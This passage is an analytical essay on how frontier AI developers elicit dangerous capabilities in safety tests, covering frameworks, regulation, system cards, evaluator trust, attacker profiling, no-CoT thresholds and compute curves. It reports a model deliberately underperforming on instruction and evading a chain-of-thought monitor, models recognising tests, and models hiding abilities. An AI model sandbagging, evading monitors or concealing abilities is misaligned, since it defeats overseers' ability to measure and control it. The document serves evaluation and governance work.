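| Tools and scaffolds | Best available scaffolds | No rule | "Appropriate" scaffolding |
| Fine-tuning | Example given for models with public weights | No rule | No specific rule |
| Version without refusals | Required | No rule | No specific rule |
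| Safety margin | Scores treated as lower bounds, no fixed margin | No fixed margin | Alert threshold below the critical level, distance not stated |

None of the three requires testing a model without chain of thought. Google names chain-of-thought monitoring as a possible safeguard against models that undermine human control, but this safeguard is weaker if a model can plan without writing anything down.

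Vague wording is common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the frameworks of 12 companies and found that most use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, and that some commitments had become weaker over time. They scored each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. These scores apply to older versions of the frameworks, and Anthropic's predates its February 2026 rewrite. They also measure what companies promised, and a company can test more thoroughly than it promised.

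### Duties to elicit and duties to disclose

European rules include some requirements on how developers test models and some on publishing what they did, whereas Californian law is almost entirely about publication.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

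The Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risk that a test misses an ability or that the model deceives the testers. Suggested methods include extra computation at test time, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The Code also sets two minimum standards. Testers must match the elicitation that relevant misusers could realistically manage, and the conditions in which people will use the model. For example, if a company sells a model as a coding agent with a command line, testing it only as a chatbot would not meet the second standard, even if it met the first.

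The Code requires signatories to give independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse. Signatories do not have to make such a version if none exists. They must also leave a margin for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test, but the Code sets no number for it. This makes the Code closer to OpenAI's framework than to the other two, although a regulator can ask whether a company has complied with the Code.

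The Code's main disclosure duties are to the EU's AI Office. Signatories send it their frameworks and a report on each model, including how they ran their evaluations and what they found. The public may get only a summary. METR (2025) has released into the public domain a sample framework that companies can use as a template, with separate standards for the evaluation team, its resources and the rigour of its tests.

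California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. Before they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and results, including how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum for reasoning effort, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning or safety margins, and it doesn't require developers to test a version of the model without refusals. A company that tested a model with one short prompt and no tools could apparently comply, if it described its tests truthfully and hadn't promised better ones. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports.

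SB 53 can indirectly create a duty to elicit a model's capabilities, because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that fines run up to $1 million per violation, but that it's unclear what counts as a violation. A court could probably tell whether a company had tested a version of its model without refusals, but it would struggle to decide whether the scaffolding was "appropriate". The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, although it also makes their promises more credible.

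The frameworks in the table may not be the ones that California enforces. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code. The Governance Framework applies parts of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says also covers internal practices beyond the legal requirements. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy. Although the scaling policy has no elicitation rules, Anthropic still has elicitation duties elsewhere, including those it accepted when it signed the Code.

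### What the system cards report

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, repeats the view that evaluations give a lower bound on capability. OpenAI writes that it tried several elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds might reveal more capability. This statement doesn't specify a scaffold or token budget, but the descriptions of some individual tests include such details. For example, one set of monitoring experiments used mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens to solve, and another compared four levels of reasoning effort.

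The biology tests seem to depart from OpenAI's framework, which calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses. Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so OpenAI counted each refusal as a success. Under this method, a model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30 would score 80%. If it could have answered only 15 of the refused questions correctly, its true score would be 65%.

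OpenAI calls the result a conservative upper bound, but it accounts only for refusals. A better scaffold might have turned some of the 20 wrong answers into right ones. The method also makes models hard to compare, because a model that refuses more will look more capable. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training. Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and OpenAI treated it as having High biological capability as a precaution.

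OpenAI published a no-CoT result, although its framework doesn't require one. On competition mathematics, AISI measured a 50% time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training and that it had little time for the tests. In December, AISI reported about 40 minutes for Astra, so both Astra figures are best treated as approximate. The difference between them is far smaller than Astra's increase over Sol.

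The card also shows that Astra can underperform on purpose, a problem that no budget or scaffold can fix. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's deliberate failures. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so the results are not evidence that it sandbags unprompted.

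On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's published HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. HealthBench does not test dangerous capabilities, but the correction shows that even a well-resourced developer can publish scores from the wrong test conditions.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and its system card includes METR's summary of the model's ability to do AI research. METR (2026) based its view on API access to the model, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It judged the model substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of the model's result on a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. The observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern an earlier snapshot of the model, so they don't cover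 any later improvements to the model or the tools around it.

Anthropic also measured how often Mythos 5.2 recognises that it is being tested. In 43% of automated behavioural audits, Anthropic's method found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The audits test the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, but the same question applies to dangerous capability evaluations.

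### What an outside evaluator takes on trust

Independent evaluations are a valuable check on system cards, which are mostly developers' accounts of their own products. But these evaluations are not fully independent, because only the developer knows some of the facts that determine whether a test was fair. METR was unusually open about this in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, then looked for reasons the estimate might be too low.

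METR ran several checks itself. It gave the model 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which did much worse than METR's, with a time horizon below one hour, though the comparison was imperfect because the sets of tasks differed. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimated time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting successful cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. None of this changed METR's conclusion that the model posed a low risk of the kinds METR had studied.

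For other facts, METR had to rely on assurances from OpenAI, and it states that it assumed these were true without verifying them. OpenAI said that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces. It also said that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

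The assurance about internal tools matters most for elicitation because METR's own experiments might not reveal whether OpenAI had a private scaffold that tripled the model's time horizon. The assurance's wording also doesn't rule out techniques that help moderately, and several of those combined could produce a large improvement.

METR's forecast also depended partly on OpenAI. METR extended the past trend on pessimistic assumptions and projected that OpenAI's models could reach a time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026, still less than it thought the dangers in question would require. The forecast provides a safety margin for six months of progress, and OpenAI supplied confidential information to support the assumptions behind it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

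Later evaluations relied on developers in similar ways. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from information that Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic let METR see the model's reasoning, but when AISI tested Astra, OpenAI's interface left out up to 80% of the reasoning summaries in long simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic has since given METR much more internal information for a separate assessment, published in November 2026, of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. That reduces the problem for one company, but an evaluator still sees only what the developer knows about and chooses to share.

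### Fine-tuning and results with and without safeguards

Critics have complained that companies rarely fine-tune their models for dangerous tasks before testing them. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, without safeguards. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent, with an older and less capable model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the newspaper that the public deserved to know if OpenAI was not keeping its promise, and that companies that skipped such tests might be underestimating the worst risks. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed method for fine-tuning tests and that it was confident in its own methods, which it described in its reports.

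Four days after that article, OpenAI published the current framework, which mentions fine-tuning only as an example for models with public weights. OpenAI met this narrower promise before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and reported that it still fell short of the High thresholds. For models that stay on its servers, including its most capable ones, OpenAI no longer makes a general promise to test versions fine-tuned for every kind of misuse.

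Another complaint is that companies rarely report the same result both before and after they apply safeguards. OpenAI's first framework provided for separate risk ratings with and without safeguards, but the second replaced these with capability thresholds and a separate judgement about safeguards. Without both results, a reader can't tell why a model looks safe. Suppose a model completes 5% of a set of dangerous tasks with its safeguards on. If it also completes 5% with them off, it probably lacks the ability, but if it completes 80%, its safety depends on whether the safeguards keep working.

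Companies publish some of the results that such a comparison needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, includes a test of how well a helpful-only version could run a simulated covert influence campaign. That version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran this test although its scaling policy doesn't require a version without refusals. The company could make the comparison fairly easily with its newest model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and Mythos is for approved organisations that need fewer restrictions. Running both on the same dangerous tasks, with the same budget and scaffold, would show how much of Fable's safety comes from its safeguards.

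## Which condition should set a safety threshold?

OpenAI's framework and the EU Code both call for testers to use the best elicitation available and to match realistic attackers, but these two requirements can lead to different decisions. Suppose a safety threshold is 60% on a set of cyber tasks. A model scores 70% with the best scaffold and a huge token budget, but would score only 45% when used by the criminals the developer worries about. The developer must add safeguards if the first score counts, but can release the model as it is if the second does.

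A regulator could always apply the threshold to a model's strongest result, or always to its result under test conditions matched to a specified attacker. Two other proposals change the threshold itself. One adds a separate threshold for reasoning the model does without writing it out, wherever safety depends on reading what the model writes. The other sets thresholds on a curve of capability against compute. A developer can combine these approaches, and the right combination depends on the threat.

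### Use the strongest elicitation available

Attackers choose their own conditions, so testing a model under weaker conditions than they would use underestimates its capability by an unknown amount. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the best models' 80% time horizon on narrow cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the safety threshold were 8 hours, the same model would be well below it on the smaller budget and well above it on the larger one.

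However, "strongest available" has no natural end point. METR (2026), in a July note on measuring ability, cites AlphaCode, whose accuracy on programming puzzles was close to zero with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Testers have to stop somewhere, and they often have little time or money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that sharply rising compute costs are putting pressure on testers, and that some get far less time with a model before its release than they used to.

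One sensible option is to stop increasing the budget when the score stops improving. METR calls this point the "practical plateau". AISI is working on a similar measure, a "minimum informative budget", by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve keep getting harder as the budget grows. If the score never levels off, this approach gives no stopping point, but the tester at least knows that the score is too low.

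The compute can also cost less than expected. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of AISI's cyber results, puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token budget at about $10, and the highest at $60. At that average, five runs at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag challenges would cost about $3,600. Building good scaffolds and fine-tuning a model for dangerous tasks probably cost far more, mainly because of staff time. Testers can save some of that money by starting with cheap methods and stopping as soon as the model crosses the threshold, since better elicitation would only confirm the result.

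Another problem with this rule, which a bigger budget doesn't solve, is that the tester may be measuring what nobody outside a research institute could do. A developer might withhold a useful model because experts with a custom scaffold got a dangerous result. If only amateurs are likely to misuse the model, withholding it achieves little.

### Match a stated attacker

The elicitation gap depends on who uses the model, so a threshold arguably should too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recommends that developers describe the attacker before they run a test, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial. The proposed description covers six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Money has five tiers, from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time ranges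 from less than a day to more than six months.

The label "moderately capable" is too vague because it fits two of Zhang's examples that need different tests. One is a microbiology graduate who works alone in a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and can spend months on the project. The other is a group of five criminals who have between $50,000 and $1 million and want to be paid within a week. The graduate already knows the science and mostly needs help with planning, so testers should recruit people with expertise and give them planning tasks. The criminals lack knowledge of their targets, so testers should check how quickly the model can supply it.

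The description also determines how testers should elicit capabilities. They can use prompts alone if the attacker can only type into a chat window, but should fine-tune the model if the attacker could do that.

Few companies describe potential attackers this specifically. Among the twelve safety policies Zhang reviewed, the clearest description came from Magic, a small developer, which imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute. Others refer to "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" actors without defining the terms. Microsoft's policy ties elicitation to the resources of likely attackers. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% on this point but noted that it doesn't specify those resources.

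Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how a test of this kind could support a claim that a model is safe. A red team of testers plays the attackers and tries hard to cause harm with the model. A red team that is at least as dangerous as the real attackers is called a "**bounding adversary**". If it fails, the developer can infer that the real attackers would fail too.

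The inference depends on how the red team's labour and skill compare with the attackers'. Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than the combined pool of lone-wolf terrorists. The whole open-source community has more labour and skill than either group, but both can use whatever scaffolds and fine-tuning methods it has published.

The number of people on a red team can be a misleading measure of its effort, because attackers may have much more time. A hundred contractors who test a model for one week put in about as many hours as one determined person does in two years. A red team also needs people with the right specialist knowledge, since a hundred good programmers could easily miss something a virologist would see.

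Even a well-chosen red team bounds the risk only while conditions stay the same, since a better scaffold may make an ordinary attacker more dangerous than the red team was. Redwood proposes treating the deployment as a series of short, stable periods. The developer would repeat the test as methods improve and restrict the model if the new result is worse.

This works only if the developer still controls the model. Once the weights are public, attackers can wait for better methods and the developer can't withdraw the model. The red team would have to stand in for everyone who might improve the model later, and Redwood doubts that a developer can build a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". The developer can still forecast how much elicitation will improve and leave a margin for it, but a forecast is much weaker evidence than a red team's failure.

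A company that wants to release a model has a reason to assume a weak attacker. Publishing its description of the attacker before the test helps, because outsiders can object while it still matters. They should look hardest at what the description leaves out. Zhang uses a study that found that nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in today's money. But Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, spent about $69 million on its chemical weapons programme. A threshold based on the typical plot would not account for the attackers who could do the most damage.

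### Add a threshold for silent reasoning

The proposals so far concern what a model can do with every aid. Some safety arguments rest instead on the fact that people, or other programs, can read what a model writes as it reasons. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, gives such an argument in two parts:

1. The model can't do the harm without a chain of thought.
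2. If the harm needs a chain of thought, it would show in the chain of thought.

The first part is a claim about the no-CoT condition, so a developer who relies on it needs a no-CoT test with its own threshold. A scaffolded score can't replace that test, because a model that finds 95 of the hundred bugs in the library example with tools might find 10 or 80 of them without CoT.

Both parts have to be true. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of the first and 90% sure of the second. The chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%, so the developer can be only 85% sure of the whole argument. Raising confidence in the first part to 99% would improve this only to 89%. A good no-CoT result therefore can't make up for doubts about the second part, which arise because written reasoning is an imperfect guide to a model's internal reasoning. Considerations that never appear in the text can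 affect an answer, and some of the text may be a justification that played no part in producing the answer. Schulz accepts that nobody can treat a chain of thought as ground truth, but expects it to be more informative when the model could not have done the task without it.

It is also unclear where to put the threshold. Most published no-CoT results come from competition mathematics, and we can't tell from them how many minutes of silent mathematics correspond to a dangerous ability. Schulz recommends testing models on the dangerous capability tasks themselves, without the chain of thought. That is hard for long tasks, because the commands and code a model has to write give it room to reason. Testers could instead break a task into questions with short answers, such as which line of a program contains the flaw, and set the threshold low enough to allow for the parts of the task these questions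 don't test.

A low threshold is easier to accept here than elsewhere, because a model can cross it without being dangerous. Once it does, the developer can no longer rely on this argument and needs another, for example that the model has no access to anything it could damage. Without a threshold, the developer might keep relying on the argument long after it had stopped being true.

### Set the threshold on a curve

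McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report capability over a range of compute budgets instead of at a single one. Results at the high end indicate what well-resourced attackers could achieve, and those at the low end indicate what is within reach of everyone else. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a machine learning conference, Noam Brown proposed that developers also update their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

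There are several ways to turn a curve into a rule, using quantities that METR describes. A threshold could limit the score at a fixed cost, so that a model may solve no more than 20% of tasks for $100 each. It could set a minimum cost for a fixed score, so that solving half of tasks must cost at least $10,000 each. Or it could limit the score at the plateau.

A threshold based on minimum cost has the advantage of accounting for falling prices. Suppose it costs $100 a task to get a model to score 50%, and the threshold is $20. If the price of tokens halves every year, the cost is $50 after one year, $25 after two and $12.50 after three. The model crosses the threshold in the third year, even though the model itself hasn't changed. A test that reported only a score at a fixed number of tokens would give the same result every year.

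Curves also help with weaker models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much compute in use to perform as well. The ratio varies between tasks, and the best results still require a lot of compute both in training and in use. But an attacker with money and a weaker model may be able to match a better model's performance on its default settings.

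However, the slope of a curve partly reflects the tester's choice of tasks. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that models may use more compute simply because they are completing larger tasks. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. If a test contains tasks of all three lengths, the score will rise as the budget becomes large enough for each group, just as a person's score would rise with a minute, an hour and then a week to work. A different mix of tasks would give the same model a different curve. Testers can avoid misreading the curve by drawing a separate one for each length of task and applying the threshold to the lengths that a real attack would involve.

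Evaluators also have to decide how to collect the data. Recording a model's score at several points during one long run takes the least compute. But a model may work differently when it is told its budget, and attackers can tell it, so separate runs with stated budgets are more realistic.

Testers also can't assume that extra compute will improve a new model's performance as much as it improved an older model's. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute on its cyber tasks. MIRI found no consistent trend in the gain per token, but the largest useful budget grew over time. A budget large enough for one model's performance to plateau may therefore be much too small for the next model.

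A developer can't set a threshold from a curve alone, even a perfect one. The point that matters depends on how much the attacker can spend, so developers also have to state what attacker they are assuming.

### Four threats

When the threat is **a novice seeking help**, testing a model alone at full strength will often overstate it, because the assisted novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse than the models did by themselves. A better test is a trial in which novices use the model with everything an ordinary product offers, since a small budget no longer means weak elicitation. At $10 a run, $1,000 pays for a hundred cyber runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Testers also should not assume that refusals will stop a novice. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information of dual-use concern despite the models' safeguards.

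Trials with people have their own errors. Participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had four hours of training beforehand, and the researchers think that novices who were better at prompting might have achieved more. A cautious developer would therefore use the top of the plausible range, a 2.6-fold improvement, rather than the best estimate of 1.4-fold. Such a trial takes eight weeks, so it isn't practical before every release. Testers can first screen the model by testing it without people, and run a trial when its score approaches a level of concern. A threshold for silent reasoning adds nothing to this test, since a novice has no reason to stop the model from writing.

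If the attacker is well funded, using the strongest elicitation is nearly the same as matching the attacker. The red team needs experts, the best scaffolds and a version of the model without refusals. It should also fine-tune the model if the developer sells fine-tuning. Testers can't spend $10 million on every release, so they will have to increase spending until performance levels off or extrapolate from results at lower budgets.

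The margin has to allow for more than one such group. In the earlier example, where the gap averaged 5 points with a standard deviation of 5, a margin of 13 points kept the chance of a wrong clearance to 5% for a single attacker. With a hundred independent groups, keeping that chance at 5% requires a margin of about 21 points. As long as the attackers depend on the developer's servers, the margin only has to last until the next test.

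If a model's weights are stolen or open, refusals and usage limits don't bind the people who have them. They can also afford to fine-tune the model, so testers should fine-tune it for the dangerous task itself. A no-CoT threshold doesn't help, because the developer can't read what the model writes on somebody else's computer.

Capability tests should assume a different attacker for theft than for release, because a thief has to get past the developer's security, which rules out most amateurs. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* matches five levels of security to five levels of attacker, in a framework adapted from earlier work on model weights. A developer could also use such a scale for its capability tests. If its security would stop a lone hacker but not an intelligence agency, it should test what an intelligence agency could do with the model.

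When a model's weights are open, anyone can use it, and an expert can fine-tune it and post the result for novices to download. The margin therefore has to cover all the improvements people will make for as long as the model is worth using. In the earlier example with a small chance of a 40-point jump from a new scaffold, only a margin above 40 points gave real protection. A margin that large was a poor choice for a model the developer could still restrict, but it is much easier to justify once the weights are public.

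**A model pursuing aims of its own.** Redwood separates this case from misuse, where a developer bounds what people can do with a model by substituting a stronger group of people. To bound what the model itself might do, the developer substitutes a version of the model that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could. Redwood calls this "generalization-bounding" elicitation, since the worry is that real use will bring out behaviour that the tests did not.

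Tests should give the model the same tokens, tools and access it will have in deployment. If a company runs a coding agent for days at a time with access to its servers, the test should allow the same. Testers should also fine-tune the model, because it might be hiding an ability. If the developer relies on reading the model's reasoning, it also needs a threshold for what the model can do without chain of thought (no-CoT), with a generous margin. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the no-CoT horizon in mathematics grew almost ninefold, so a margin smaller than that would have been used up in a single release.

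The table lists the test that seems best for each threat. The point margins come from the invented examples and show only which margins should be wider.

| Threat | Condition | Budget | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice seeking help | Trial of novices using the full product, with the model alone as a first screen | Up to $1,000 and several weeks per person | Judge by the top of the plausible range, such as 2.6-fold instead of 1.4-fold |
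| Well-funded attacker | Expert red team, best scaffolds, no refusals, and fine-tuning if the developer sells it | Up to the plateau, or an extrapolation to $1 million or more | About 21 points, with new tests as methods improve |
| Stolen or open weights | The same, always with fine-tuning for the dangerous task | Up to the plateau, then a projection for cheaper tokens | Over 40 points for open weights; for theft, depends on who could get past security |
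| Model with its own aims | Tools and access as in real use, fine-tuning against hidden abilities, and a no-CoT test if safety rests on reading its reasoning | The tokens and time it gets in real use | At least ninefold on the no-CoT horizon; for the rest, enough to cover any extra access it might gain |

### Can a cutoff move between conditions?

No developer will run all of these tests on every model, so developers may want to set a threshold under resource-intensive conditions and check it with a less demanding test. They first need evidence of how scores under the two conditions correspond, as examiners do when they shorten an exam but want to keep the old pass mark.

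For AI models, the evidence would come from running many models under both conditions. Researchers could then find the small-budget score that best separates models above the large-budget threshold from those below it, and check the result on models they had left out. AISI's horizons give a rough example. At the frontier, the horizon was about seven times as long with 50 million tokens as with 2.5 million, so a threshold of 8 hours on the large budget would correspond to about 70 minutes on the small one. Another recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, a factor of six, which would put the small-budget cutoff at 80 minutes.

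Those two figures agree fairly well, but the conversion won't stay valid for long. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with the large budget. If the horizon on the small budget doubles every 4.7 months, AISI's earlier estimate, and the difference in steepness persists, then after a year the factor of seven would grow to about 20, and the right cutoff for the small-budget test would fall from 70 minutes to 24. A developer who still used 70 minutes would clear a model that scored an hour on the small-budget test but could do 20-hour tasks on the large budget. Developers would therefore have to repeat the comparison with each generation of models.

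Margins are even harder to convert. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. Fifteen points on a short test may be a much bigger or smaller difference in ability than fifteen points on a long one. Even without equal steps, researchers can link two cutoffs, because they only need to know which models fall on each side. But they have to estimate the margin separately for each condition.

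For some pairs of conditions, there may be no usable way to convert a threshold from one to the other. Written reasoning helps far more with some kinds of task than with others, so a no-CoT threshold needs separate evidence about which abilities are dangerous when a model can use them without written reasoning.

### The cost of a wrong threshold

A developer may release a dangerous model without enough protection if the threshold is too high, or restrict a harmless one if it is too low. Unnecessary restrictions stop security teams from using the model to find flaws in their own systems and deprive medical researchers of a useful assistant. A company with strict thresholds may also lose customers to less careful rivals. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) warns that this pressure could cause a race to the bottom, and proposes minimum thresholds that all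 companies share.

A low threshold can also stop separating the more dangerous models from the rest. This happens if every new model crosses it, or if the developer can't show that any of them stays below it. Zhang quotes Anthropic's warning from February 2026 that a clear rule-out of its next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

A simple calculation shows how to balance the two errors. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm from releasing it without a safeguard if it is, and C the cost of applying the safeguard if it isn't. The safeguard is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

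p > C/(C + H)

The developer should act once the chance of danger reaches about 5% if H is 20 times C, or 20% if H is only four times C.

H depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from each type of attack as the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 for a model the public can use on the developer's servers, lower if only approved customers have access, and potentially higher than 1 for open weights. To take an invented example, suppose a publicly available model raises the success rate of 10,000 attacks a year from 2% to 3%, and each success does $1 million of damage. The extra harm is $100 million a year. If releasing the weights tripled the exposure, the extra harm would be $300 million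 a year.

The real inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues describe their success rates and exposure factors as illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to propose any number. The method is still useful because a developer who uses it must state the assumptions behind a threshold, and others can then dispute them one at a time.

C varies just as much, since safeguards range from mild to drastic. Suppose C is a hundredth of H for monitoring users more closely and a quarter of H for withholding a model. By the same formula, the developer should start monitoring when the chance of danger reaches 1%, but withhold the model only at 20%. With one threshold for both, the developer would either start monitoring far too late or withhold many models that are safe to release.
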